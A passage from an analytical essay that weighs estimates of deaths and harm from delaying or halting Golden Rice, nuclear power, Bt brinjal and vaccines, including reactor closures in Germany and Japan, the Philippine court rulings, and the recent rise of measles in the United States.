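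This explains well how one bad event could waste so many years, so Stone and Glover's evidence does not show that the regulators were blameless. But it does not justify the 2002 start date. In 2002 the only Golden Rice was the original version, which had very little beta-carotene, and nobody grew any in a field until 2004. If a good variety would have been ready in 2007 under lighter rules, the undiscounted loss up to 2012 halves, to about 1 million DALYs. If it would have taken until 2012, the loss over that decade is zero.

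Critics also said that other remedies made the rice unnecessary. Wesseler and Zilberman agreed that it would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives existed everywhere, but noted that vitamin A deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa despite decades of capsules and fortified food. They think Golden Rice would be a cheap addition to these. Their estimate is better supported on this point than on timing, because it starts from the burden that remained in India with the existing programmes in place.

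### Approval and court rulings in the Philippines

The Philippines has since been a more direct test of what campaigners can do once a variety is ready. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States found the rice safe to eat in 2018, and Philippine regulators did so in December 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety with IRRI.

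Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of farmers, scientists and activists, went to court in October 2022 to challenge Golden Rice and a GM eggplant that makes its own insecticide. In April 2023 the Supreme Court issued a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine remedy that protects the right to a healthy environment (MindaNews, *Supreme Court issues writ of kalikasan against Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*, 2023). A year later the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both crops.

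The judges reasoned that conflicting scientific views and uncertainty about the crops created "potential severe and grave threats" to people and the environment. They barred commercial growing until the agencies submit proof of safety and of compliance with the law, according to Daily Tribune's *DA no comment on CA's GMO verdict* (2024). This puts the burden of proof where strong versions of the precautionary principle put it. The requirement is also a weak exit condition, meaning an advance statement of what evidence would end a restriction. Four regulators had already judged the rice safe to eat, and "proof of safety" doesn't specify what more would be enough.

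In August 2024 the court lifted its restrictions on other GM products because the companies and institutes affected had not been given a hearing, the Philippine Daily Inquirer reported. It kept the ban on the two crops, and PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. Golden Rice apparently remained barred in December 2025. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) describes a US Department of Agriculture report from that month, when the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the government had halted projects to distribute the rice.

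In July 2026, ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes GM crops, wrongly reported in *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026) that PhilRice had announced a successful harvest of Golden Rice. PhilRice's announcement, *Healthier rice posts high yield in Ilocos Norte*, concerns a conventionally bred rice called Zinc Rice 2 and does not mention Golden Rice. Zinc Rice 2 is also different from the GM rice with extra iron and zinc that regulators approved in April 2026.

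| Rice | Extra nutrient | How breeders made it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Rice (NSIC Rc 682, or Malusog 1) | Beta-carotene | Genetic modification | Regulators approved it in 2021; the appeals court revoked the permit in 2024 |
| Zinc Rice 2 (NSIC Rc 648) | Zinc | Conventional breeding | Farmers are growing it |
| HIZ039 | Iron and zinc | Genetic modification | Regulators approved it in April 2026; varieties still need registration |

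The approval of HIZ039 shows that the narrower ruling left regulators free to approve other GM crops. Masipag wants them to suspend the approval. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports the group's argument that poor nutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which better seeds will not fix. The group also fears that farmers will fall into debt to the corporations that own GM crops, though a government institute and IRRI developed HIZ039.

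The court case stopped Golden Rice, but it probably has not caused many deaths so far. Farmers grew very little of the rice before the ruling. In one northern province, PhilRice had allocated 120 kg of seed for three hectares, and DA Ilocos, the regional agriculture office, said the rice was for areas with high malnutrition and not yet for general sale. Vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children had also fallen from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008, well before the rice was available.

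It is also unclear how many people would have eaten Golden Rice. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey of 333 Filipino adults, who were more willing to eat the rice if they had reliable information about it and expected to find it in shops. Survey answers are a weak guide to what poor families would buy. Farmers also have little reason to grow it. GM maize covers 741,000 hectares in the Philippines, despite opposition from the same campaigners, because it cuts farmers' losses to insects. Golden Rice doesn't increase the harvest, so farmers would gain only if someone paid more for it.

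### Deaths that nuclear power prevented

The nuclear estimates use the same method but start from the amount of electricity produced instead of the number of users. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated how many people would have died if other power stations had produced the electricity that the world's reactors generated between 1971 and 2009. They estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution and caused about 4,900 deaths.

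The reactors' output is recorded, and the death rates come from research on air pollution. The main assumption is that, without the reactors, almost all of this electricity would have come from coal. That is fair for the United States or Germany, but France built most of its reactors to replace imported oil, which kills fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity.

Which fuel nuclear power replaces matters even more for the future. Kharecha and Hansen calculated that nuclear power could prevent another 420,000 deaths by 2050 if it replaced gas, and about 7 million if it replaced coal. Benjamin Sovacool and several other energy researchers objected that they should also have compared nuclear power with renewables and energy saving. That is a strong objection for decisions made today, but a weak one for the 1970s, when wind and solar power were expensive and little used.

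These figures measure the benefit of the reactors that utilities built, but not what the world lost because utilities stopped building, the loss that critics blame on campaigners.

### Reworking the estimate of reactors not built

Peter Lang of the Australian National University estimated that loss in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017). He found that reactors got cheaper each time the amount built doubled, until the late 1960s and 1970s, when costs began to rise and construction slowed. He calculated that if the early trends had continued until 2015, reactors would have cost about a tenth of what they do now and could have replaced between 69,000 and 186,000 terawatt-hours of electricity from coal and gas. The larger amount would have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths.

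The world's reactors had produced roughly 80,000 terawatt-hours by 2015. The high figure implies a total more than three times that, which would have required construction to keep accelerating for decades. The low figure assumes steadier building and still implies nearly twice the actual total.

The table shows how the estimate of 9.5 million deaths changes with slower building and then with less deadly alternatives to nuclear power. The first three rows use the rate implied by Lang's high case, about 51 deaths for each terawatt-hour replaced.

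| Assumption | Extra nuclear output (terawatt-hours) | Deaths per terawatt-hour replaced | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang's accelerating construction | 186,000 | 51 | 9.5 million |
| Steady construction | 69,000 | 51 | 3.5 million |
| Half the extra reactors of the steady case | 34,500 | 51 | 1.8 million |
| The same, with about 25 deaths for coal, as Our World in Data estimates | 34,500 | 25 | 860,000 |
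| The same, with gas (3 deaths) as a third of what the reactors replace | 34,500 | 18 | 610,000 |

Slower building alone cuts the estimate of 9.5 million deaths to less than a fifth, and all the changes together cut it to about one-sixteenth. The last row still shows a very large number of deaths, and it is based on about 40% more nuclear power than the world had, which seems achievable given how fast France and Sweden built reactors. The last two rows probably understate the deaths, because much of the coal that new reactors might have replaced was burned in dirtier plants than the European ones behind the Our World in Data figure. A range of roughly 0.5 to 4 million is easier to defend than 9.5 million.

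Lang's calculation also assumes that the extra reactors would have been as safe as the real ones. Some of the rising cost paid for better safety equipment, so cheaper reactors built quickly might have had more accidents. A disaster that killed 60,000 people, the highest of the common estimates for Chernobyl, would reduce the high estimate of 9.5 million by less than 1% and the lower estimate of 610,000 by about a tenth.

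### Who or what caused the delay

None of these calculations can show why the delay happened. Wesseler and Zilberman would get 1.4 million DALYs for any ten-year delay that began in 2002, whether campaigners or a laboratory fire caused it. Lang would get the same 9.5 million deaths if utilities had stopped ordering reactors because demand for electricity was growing more slowly. He dated the start of the trouble to before the Three Mile Island accident, and he called for research into what had held nuclear power back.

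To estimate the harm a campaign did by delaying a technology, a modeller has to multiply the harm from the delay by the share of the delay that the campaign caused. If campaigners caused a quarter of a delay that led to 64,000 deaths, their share is 16,000 deaths. Wesseler and Zilberman effectively set that share at 100% when they called the whole loss the economic power of the opposition. In their reply, they blamed "misguided regulations" instead and said the opposition was mainly responsible for those regulations in India, but they did not trace how campaigners had influenced Indian officials.

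The larger loss and the clearer evidence of blame are also in different countries. India had far more vitamin A-deficient children than the Philippines, but the delay there had several causes, including an unfinished product. In the Philippines, a court revoked a permit at the request of named campaigners, but few people were eating the rice.

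## Natural experiments: reactors shut early and a crop approved on one side of a border

The modellers who estimated the losses from delaying Golden Rice had to guess how many people would have eaten it. An economist studying the closure of a working reactor doesn't have to guess how much it was used, because grid records show how much electricity it produced until it stopped and which power stations increased their output afterwards. The economist still has to estimate what would have happened if the reactor had stayed open, but only for a few years and for a power system whose plants, fuel prices and customers are known. Lang, by contrast, had to imagine decades of reactors that nobody built.

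A reactor closure works best as a natural experiment when it is abrupt and unrelated to the electricity market. Owners usually close power stations that are old or losing money, often because demand is falling, and any later change in pollution may come from the falling demand. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident began, the German government took eight of the country's seventeen reactors offline. Protesters may have influenced that decision, but it was unrelated to the price of coal.

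### Germany

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied those eight closures and two more in 2015 and 2017. Comparing the months just before and after March 2011 shows that coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost nuclear output. Comparisons over several years are less reliable, because coal became much cheaper and Germany doubled its renewable capacity.

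They therefore trained a machine-learning program to predict how hard each power station would run, given electricity demand, the weather, fuel costs and which other stations were available. The training data were about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017. Wind and solar plants run whenever the weather allows, so Jarvis and colleagues subtracted their output from demand. To include imports, they treated each border connection as another power station.

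They then ran the program twice for 2010 to 2017, once with actual conditions and once assuming that the closed reactors had kept running at 80% of capacity, which left less demand for other stations to meet. The difference between the runs is the estimated effect of the closures. On records held back for testing, the program accounted for 61% of the variation in hourly output and 93% in yearly output, so the yearly totals are much more reliable. One weakness is that the program was trained on years when most of these reactors had already shut, but had to predict a system with more nuclear power.

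On average, the closures cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38%. Hard coal supplied 28.5 terawatt-hours of the replacement, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Applying Our World in Data's death rates for coal and gas to the same replacement power gives roughly 900, so their estimate is plausible.

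They estimate the total cost at 12.2 billion dollars a year. Deaths account for 8.7 billion of that, valued at 7.9 million dollars each, which is what economists estimate Germans would collectively pay to prevent one death. Climate damage adds 1.8 billion and higher running costs 1.6 billion. They value the benefits, a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste, at only 0.2 billion.

### Why the estimate fell

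In the 2022 journal article of the same name, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha put the cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year. The change of currency explains little of the fall from 12.2 billion dollars, which was about 10.8 billion euros at 2017 exchange rates. In *Out of phase*, a summary of the article, Deschenes (2022) notes that the data now extend to 2019 but does not explain the lower figure.

The most likely reason is a change in how they counted the deaths and valued them in money, because the working paper's total was already very sensitive to both. Its main estimate used the emissions that power stations reported. A second method used readings from pollution monitors near the stations and counted only people living within 20 km. It put the cost of the deaths at 4.3 billion dollars a year, which implies about 540 deaths and would cut the total to 7.8 billion. Valuing each death at 3 million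 dollars, as the OECD does for Germany, cuts the original total to 6.4 billion without changing the number of deaths. Making both changes gives about 5 billion dollars, or 4.5 billion euros, which is inside the 2022 range.

Later estimates of the death toll differ even more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) also uses hourly data and concludes that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by keeping its reactors. WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, estimated more than 24,000 deaths using standard health factors from the World Health Organization. It wrongly describes this as six times the most pessimistic estimate for Chernobyl, since some estimates for Chernobyl go up to 60,000.

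| Estimate for Germany | Deaths reported | Approximate deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues, 2019, from reported emissions | 1,100 a year | 1,100 |
| Jarvis and colleagues, 2019, from pollution monitors | Valued at 4.3 billion dollars a year | 540 |
| Pineda and colleagues, 2025 | 5,800 in all | 450 |
| WePlanet | More than 24,000 in all | 1,900 |

(The last two yearly figures spread the totals over 2011 to 2023, when the last reactors closed.)

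The estimates differ by a factor of four, mainly because researchers disagree about how far pollution travels and how deadly a given dose is. All of them are in the hundreds of deaths a year or higher.

### Did wind and solar power fill the gap?

Germany's renewable output grew by more than its nuclear output fell, and its coal output stayed roughly level from 2010 to 2017. Supporters of the phase-out cite these trends in its defence, but the trends don't show what would have happened without it. If the reactors had kept running, the new wind and solar farms would have replaced coal instead, and coal output would have fallen.

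A better version of the argument is that the closures made Germany build renewables faster. After the decision, the government raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% to 35% of electricity. Jarvis and colleagues tested the argument by assuming that without the closures Germany would have had 30 terawatt-hours less renewable electricity by 2017. That assumption reduced their estimate of the yearly cost from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. To cancel the cost, the closures would have had to bring about an extra 53 terawatt-hours a year. Some Germans would say they did, because the promise to abandon nuclear power helped persuade the public to pay for wind and solar, but hourly records from power stations can't show whether that is true.

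Germany had agreed in 2000 to close its reactors by about 2022, and Angela Merkel's government extended their lives only in 2010. Under the earlier plan, several of the eight reactors would have closed within a few years anyway. The estimates therefore measure the cost of reversing the extension, which is larger than the cost compared with the earlier plan.

### The Tennessee Valley

A similar substitution happened in the United States a generation earlier. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, shut its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants in 1985 and kept them closed for several years. According to Lincoln Daily News, the closures resulted from inspections that followed the Three Mile Island accident. The economist Edson Severnini studied what happened to air pollution and newborn babies in the counties around the authority's coal plants.

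Coal plants replaced almost all of the lost output, but some increased production far more than others, so Severnini could compare the areas around them. The Paradise plant in Kentucky supplied almost a quarter of the increase, and climatechange.ie reports that particle pollution near it rose by 27% within 18 months. In the counties where pollution rose most, babies were on average 134 grams lighter at birth, according to Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns*. Low birth weight is associated with poorer health and lower earnings later in life.

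The effect on birth weight is surprisingly large. Smoking throughout pregnancy lowers birth weight by about 200 grams, and a 27% rise in particles should have a much smaller effect. Severnini had only a few plants and counties to compare, so the true effect may well be smaller. The evidence that coal replaced nuclear power is much firmer, since it comes from production records.

The danger at Browns Ferry was real, because a fire in 1975 had disabled many of its safety systems. Inspectors who find faults in a reactor have good reason to stop it. But the shutdowns harmed people living near the coal plants, and the inspectors had no duty to consider that harm. The authority might have reduced it by closing its reactors one after another or by running its cleanest coal plants hardest.

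### Japan: higher bills and colder homes

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) looked for a different kind of substitution harm in Japan. All of the country's reactors had stopped by May 2012, and power companies burned imported gas, oil and coal instead, which cost more. Their paper, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, compared regions that had depended on reactors to very different degrees. By the end of 2014, household electricity prices had risen 38% in the Tokyo region, which used to get 28% of its power from reactors, and 14% in Okinawa, which had none.

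Most Japanese homes use electric air conditioners for heating as well as cooling. Neidell and colleagues followed 21 large cities month by month from 2007 to 2014. Households cut their electricity use a month or two after each price rise, especially in winter. Very cold weather killed more people where prices had risen more. The researchers estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014, and more than 4,500 if the rest of the country responded in the same way.

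The national figure is less certain, because people in large cities may heat their homes differently from people elsewhere. Many people in the far north, for instance, use kerosene. Oil was also expensive in those years, which is probably why electricity prices rose even in Okinawa. Some of the increase would therefore have happened if the reactors had kept running. On the other hand, these figures leave out deaths from the extra air pollution.

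Neidell and colleagues estimated the effect of prices separately from the public's wider effort to save energy. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) studied that effort. The government had set different electricity-saving targets for different regions, and deaths rose where the targets were stricter, above all on very hot days when people left their air conditioners off. Guojun He estimates about 7,710 extra deaths a year, according to Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. That is several times the toll from higher prices. But the tsunami had also knocked out coal-fired stations, so the reactor closures were not the only reason Japan was short of power. And the government could have asked for savings while telling elderly people to keep their air conditioners on.

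### Comparing the closures with the accident

The 2019 version of the Japanese study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, states in its abstract that stopping the reactors contributed to more deaths than the accident did. The 2021 version makes this claim only in the main text, where it cites a projection of 130 deaths from radiation. The claim's accuracy depends on whether deaths from the evacuation count as deaths from the accident.

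Japan keeps an official count of "disaster-related deaths", which are deaths from worsening injuries or from illness brought on by the strain of evacuation. By the end of 2025 the count for Fukushima prefecture was 2,350, according to the Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026). It covers the earthquake and tsunami as well as the nuclear accident, but most of the Fukushima deaths probably resulted from the nuclear evacuation. Tomioka, a town of about 16,000 people near the plant, recorded 456, almost as many as all of Iwate prefecture, which the tsunami devastated. About 40% of the Fukushima deaths came more than a year after the disaster, compared with 4% in Iwate and Miyagi, where radiation kept far fewer people from home.

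The tally is imprecise because officials count a death only if the family applies for a condolence payment, and each local government decides for itself what qualifies, according to Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026). If the nuclear accident caused about 2,000 of these deaths, its toll is higher than the 1,280 deaths that Neidell and colleagues measured in the cities but lower than their national estimate of 4,500. Adding the deaths that He and Tanaka attribute to energy saving would make the shutdown's toll much higher than the accident's, though some of those deaths would have happened anyway.

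The evacuation was a safety measure. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017) calculated that the radiation doses people avoided were too small to justify moving them away for years. Officials could not have known that in the first days, because it was unclear how much radiation would escape. By the following year they had much better measurements, but many residents still could not go home.

### The accident that did not happen

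All of these studies measure the harm from closures over a few years, which is too short to show the benefit of preventing a rare disaster. Jarvis and colleagues therefore asked how likely a disaster would have to be for the German closures to be worth their cost. They assumed that the phase-out reduced nuclear output for 21 years, at a total cost of about 250 billion dollars. The highest estimate of Fukushima's cost is about 750 billion dollars, so the closures would break even if an accident of that size had a one in three chance of happening in Germany within those 21 years.

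The real chance of such an accident was probably far lower. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated that the world's reactors together have an even chance of an accident like Fukushima, or worse, every 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4% of those reactors, which implies a chance of 1% or less over 21 years. Even at 3 billion euros a year, the bottom of the 2022 range, the closures would break even only if the chance of an accident were about one in ten. At a 1% chance, the accident would have to cost around 7 trillion dollars for the closures to break even, roughly twice Germany's annual economic output.

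As with GM crops, a few years without a disaster prove little. Even if the chance of a disaster over 21 years had been one in three, there would have been an 87% chance of getting through the first seven without one. The case against closure has to rest on the worldwide accident record and on what engineers know about the reactors. That record contains very few large accidents, so the 1% estimate could be several times too low. But the closures would have been worthwhile only if it were at least ten times too low, or if a German accident would have cost much more than Fukushima, where the wind carried most of the radioactive material out to sea.

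### Bt brinjal in India and Bangladesh

Brinjal is the South Asian name for aubergine. Its worst pest is a moth whose caterpillars tunnel into the fruit, and many farmers spray insecticide dozens of times a season to kill them. The Indian seed company Mahyco inserted a Bt gene to protect the plant. India's regulatory committee cleared the crop in October 2009, but in February 2010 the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, stopped its release after heated public meetings. He said the moratorium would last until independent studies had established the crop's safety to the satisfaction of both the public and scientists. This condition is as vague as the Philippine court's demand for proof of safety, and it lets anyone who remains dissatisfied block the crop.

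Mahyco had also shared the gene with Bangladesh's public agricultural research institute, which bred it into local varieties. Bangladesh approved four of them in October 2013, and twenty farmers planted them in 2014. India and Bangladesh share the pest and, near the border, much the same climate and diet, so Bangladesh is a reasonable guide to what Indian farmers gave up.

Farmers who choose a new crop may be richer or more skilled than those who do not, so comparing the two groups can be misleading. Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues (2021), in *The Impacts of GM Foods*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial of 1,200 farmers in 200 Bangladeshi villages during the 2017–18 season. Farmers in a randomly chosen half of the villages grew Bt brinjal, while the rest grew the same variety without the Bt gene.

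The Bt farmers harvested 51% more per hectare, partly because they threw away fewer damaged fruits. They used about two-fifths less pesticide, sprayed about half as often, and more than doubled their net income from the crop. Among farmers who already had health problems consistent with pesticide poisoning, the share reporting symptoms was 11.5 percentage points lower in the Bt group.

Reports from farmers outside the trial were more mixed. Newspapers reported in 2014 that some of the first twenty farmers had lost much of their crop, and UBINIG, a Bangladeshi research group that opposes GM crops, interviewed farmers who said they would not plant it again. The crop's developers blamed late planting and bacterial wilt, a disease the gene does not prevent. Those explanations are plausible, though the farmers bore the losses either way, and twenty farmers are too few to settle the matter.

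The entomologist Anthony Shelton, who led an American-funded project promoting Bt brinjal, surveyed farmers with colleagues a year after the trial and found yields about 20% higher than for other varieties. This gain, smaller than the trial's, is probably closer to what an ordinary farmer can expect, since the survey compared Bt brinjal with whatever neighbouring farmers grew. By 2018 about 27,000 farmers, roughly one in six brinjal growers in Bangladesh, had adopted it. The American aid agency USAID also paid for the randomised trial. Opponents regard this as a conflict of interest, though random assignment leaves a funder less room to influence the result than a survey does.

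A single season cannot show whether the benefits will last. The varieties use one Bt gene, Cry1Ac, which was already used in Indian cotton, and by 2010 a major cotton pest in western India had evolved resistance to it. Bangladeshi farmers are supposed to delay resistance by planting ordinary brinjal around the edge of each field, so that resistant moths breed with susceptible ones. If many do not, the moth may adapt, and farmers will go back to spraying.

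India's moratorium did not keep the crop out entirely. In 2019, officials in the state of Haryana found a farmer growing Bt brinjal illegally, in a field that nobody had been checking for resistant moths, and destroyed the plants.

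## Disease records: what followed vaccine scares and official pauses

Most rich countries require doctors to report cases of whooping cough and measles, and many have kept yearly counts for decades. Researchers can compare the counts before and after a vaccine scare, as the economists in Germany did with grid records from before and after the reactor closures. The counts are too low, because many patients never see a doctor and doctors miss mild cases. Both diseases also come in waves every few years, even when vaccination is steady, so one bad year is weak evidence of a scare's effect. But a large rise that lasts until vaccination recovers is hard to explain without the fall in vaccination.

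### Whooping cough in Britain

The whooping cough vaccine of the 1970s contained whole killed bacteria and often gave babies a fever and a sore leg. The British scare, however, was about fits and permanent brain damage. The London doctors' 1974 report described 36 children, 12 of whom had already shown signs of trouble, such as convulsions, before their injections, according to Gavi's *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare*. Babies receive the vaccine at the age when several brain disorders first appear, so some will fall ill soon after an injection by coincidence.

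Gordon Stewart, a professor of public health, argued that the whooping cough vaccine's small benefit did not outweigh its danger, and some family doctors advised parents against it. By 1978 only about 30% of British children were protected, down from roughly 80%, and in some areas the figure was 9%. Three epidemics followed. In 1978 alone, doctors reported more than 65,000 cases and 12 deaths.

The government commissioned a large study, which in 1981 put the risk of permanent brain damage at one in 310,000 doses. At three doses each for about 700,000 births a year, that is about seven children a year. Later reviewers doubted even that estimate, and in 1988 a High Court judge ruled that nobody had proved a link. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been blamed on the vaccine and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy.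 A fever after the injection may have set off the first fit, but the epilepsy would very probably have developed anyway.

British health authorities never withdrew the vaccine. They published new evidence that it worked and later paid family doctors who met vaccination targets, and uptake passed 90% in the early 1990s.

### Twelve countries compared

*Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control* (Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues, 1998) compared whooping cough in two groups of countries. Hungary, Poland, East Germany and the United States had kept vaccination high. In Britain, Sweden, Japan, Russia, Ireland, Italy, West Germany and Australia, published research described opposition that had disrupted vaccination. Reported whooping cough was 10 to 100 times less common in the first group.

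Sweden had one of the steepest falls in whooping cough vaccination. Coverage dropped from 90% in 1974 to 12% in 1979, when the Swedish medical society abandoned the vaccine and decided to wait for a better one. In the early 1980s, about one in 30 Swedish children under five had a reported case of whooping cough each year. Neighboring Norway kept vaccinating and had about a hundredth of Sweden's rate.

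These records are strong evidence that disease returns when vaccination falls, but weaker evidence that campaigners cause the fall. West German coverage was about 11% for children born in 1976 and the same for those born in 1983, so it did not collapse between those years. Doctors there saw whooping cough as a normal childhood illness. In Italy, 87% of mothers said they would follow their paediatrician's advice, but in some regions only 20% of paediatricians recommended the vaccine. Gangarosa and colleagues call this a "passive" movement, which stretches the meaning of "movement".

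The United States belongs in the first group only because the alarm there did not cause vaccination to collapse. A television programme called *Vaccine Roulette* frightened many parents in 1982, and lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the market. But schools required the vaccine, doctors' organisations defended it, and 90 to 95% of children starting school had received it. Gangarosa and colleagues therefore sorted the countries partly by whether the movement against the vaccine succeeded, so their ratio measures the harm when such a movement succeeds and cannot show how often that happens.

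### Why Japan's case cuts both ways

In the winter of 1974–75, two Japanese babies died within a day of receiving the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The health ministry stopped using the whooping cough component, then allowed it again only for children over two. Coverage among infants fell from nearly 80% in 1974 to 10% in 1976. Japan recorded no deaths from whooping cough in 1974, but an epidemic in 1979 caused more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths. The age limit made the epidemic deadlier, because babies in their first months are the most likely to die.

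The alarm also pushed Japanese scientists to develop an acellular vaccine, which contains a few purified proteins instead of whole bacteria and causes fewer fevers. Japan introduced it in 1981, and cases fell sharply. Other rich countries switched later. Gangarosa and colleagues credit opponents of the old vaccine with highlighting the need for a safer one and encouraging better monitoring and payments for injured children. The campaigners were right that the old vaccine was unpleasant, though probably wrong that it caused brain damage.

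The new vaccine's protection fades faster than the old one's, and reported cases have risen in many countries that adopted it, especially among older children and adults, according to *Evaluation of Whole-Cell and Acellular Pertussis Vaccines*. The World Health Organization advises countries to switch only if they can provide booster doses.

Japan could have developed the new vaccine without stopping the old one. Britain and the United States kept using the whole-cell vaccine until acellular ones had been through large trials. If Japan had done the same, it might still have had the better vaccine and prevented most of the 41 children's deaths. Defenders of the halt can argue that nobody would have paid for the research so early without a public crisis, which is possible but can't be checked.

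### The measles vaccine and autism

When Wakefield presented the 1998 paper to the press, he advised parents to choose separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines until researchers knew more. In England the share of two-year-olds who had received the combined vaccine (MMR) fell from 92% in 1995–96 to 80% in 2003–04.

The journalist Brian Deer later found that lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers had paid Wakefield, and that the paper misreported the children's medical histories. Britain's medical regulator struck Wakefield off in 2010. The best single test of the claimed link between MMR and autism is a Danish study published in 2019, which followed 657,461 children and found autism no more common among those who had received the vaccine. The American Academy of Pediatrics has counted more than 40 good studies in seven countries, covering 5.6 million people, with no sign of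 a link, according to Pharmacy Times' *CDC’s Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging*.

Measles came back slowly. England and Wales had 56 confirmed cases in 1998 and 1,370 in 2008. In 2012–13 an outbreak around Swansea produced about 1,200 reported cases, many among teenagers whose parents had refused the vaccine a decade earlier, and one death. By then uptake among toddlers was back above 90%. Measles killed a handful of people in Britain, far fewer than the whooping cough epidemics had, because most children were still vaccinated and hospitals can treat the worst complications.

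### The United States in 2025 and 2026

The idea that vaccines cause autism has since reached the American government. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-time critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. That November the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, rewrote its web page *Autism and Vaccines*. The agency now rejects its earlier statement that vaccines do not cause autism, arguing that research has never excluded a role for those given in infancy. No study can rule out a possibility completely, so no research could meet this standard. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026.

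In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for all children from 17 to 11. A federal judge blocked the change in March because the agency had not consulted its advisory committee (Mosbergen, 2026, *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*). In August President Trump signed an order calling for similar cuts and for manufacturers to split the MMR vaccine into three injections. No company sells the separate vaccines in the United States, so parents who waited for them would leave their children unprotected against measles, mumps and rubella.

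The order has little legal force, and KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) concluded that it was unlikely to have an immediate or sweeping effect. The committee has stopped meeting. In October, Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reported that a judge had barred Kennedy's chosen members and that the government was appealing.

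Measles has spread faster in the United States than at any time since 1991. The CDC (2026) recorded 285 cases in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025, and the 2026 total had reached 6,943 by 3 December (Parkinson, *Measles Update*, 2026). The CDC lists 12 deaths this year, up from three in 2025, while state health departments count at least 15. About 97% of this year's patients were unvaccinated or had no known vaccination record, and 775 went to hospital (Xinhua, *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026*, 2026). On 17 November the United States lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000, which a country keeps only if no strain circulates continuously for a year (ABC News, *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says*, 2026).

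Much of the decline in MMR coverage came before Kennedy took office. Coverage among children starting school fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, and was 92.4% the following year. Most of those children had reached the age for their first dose before his term began. The pandemic interrupted routine appointments, more parents claimed exemptions, and doubts about Covid vaccines may have spread to older vaccines. Any effect of the new federal policy on school-entry figures will appear only as today's toddlers start school.

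Measles has also surged elsewhere. Canada lost its elimination status in November 2025, and countries in the Americas reported 48,690 cases and 51 deaths in the first 31 weeks of 2026, according to *Measles in the Region of the Americas* (2026) from PAHO, the World Health Organization's regional office. More infected travellers made the virus more likely to reach unvaccinated communities.

National averages hide communities with low vaccination coverage. Since measles can spread wherever coverage is much below 95%, a few schools at 70% can sustain an outbreak in a country at 92%. But people do respond to outbreaks. MMR vaccinations rose 55% during New Mexico's outbreak in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year’s outbreak* (2026).

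### HPV vaccine in Japan

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer. Japan added the HPV vaccine to its national programme in April 2013, when about 70% of girls in the first eligible age groups had received it. Television reports then showed girls with chronic pain, seizures and difficulty walking, which their families blamed on the injections. In June 2013, the health ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine. The vaccine stayed free, but local governments no longer sent reminders. Coverage among the next girls to become eligible fell below 1%.

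In 2015 the city of Nagoya surveyed young women about 24 symptoms that people had linked to the HPV vaccine. Sadao Suzuki and Akihiro Hosono analysed nearly 30,000 replies and found that vaccinated women did not report these symptoms significantly more often. Fewer than half of those surveyed replied, so the study alone could have missed a small effect, but much larger Scandinavian studies based on medical records were also reassuring. The girls' symptoms were real, but similar ones occur among unvaccinated teenagers.

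Most of the harm from this scare is still to come, because cervical cancer usually develops decades after infection. In *Impact of HPV Vaccine Hesitancy on Cervical Cancer in Japan* (2020), Kate Simms and colleagues modelled women born between 1994 and 2007, comparing actual vaccine coverage with coverage that had stayed at about 70%. They estimated that the loss of vaccination would cause 24,600 to 27,300 extra cancers and 5,000 to 5,700 extra deaths over those women's lifetimes.

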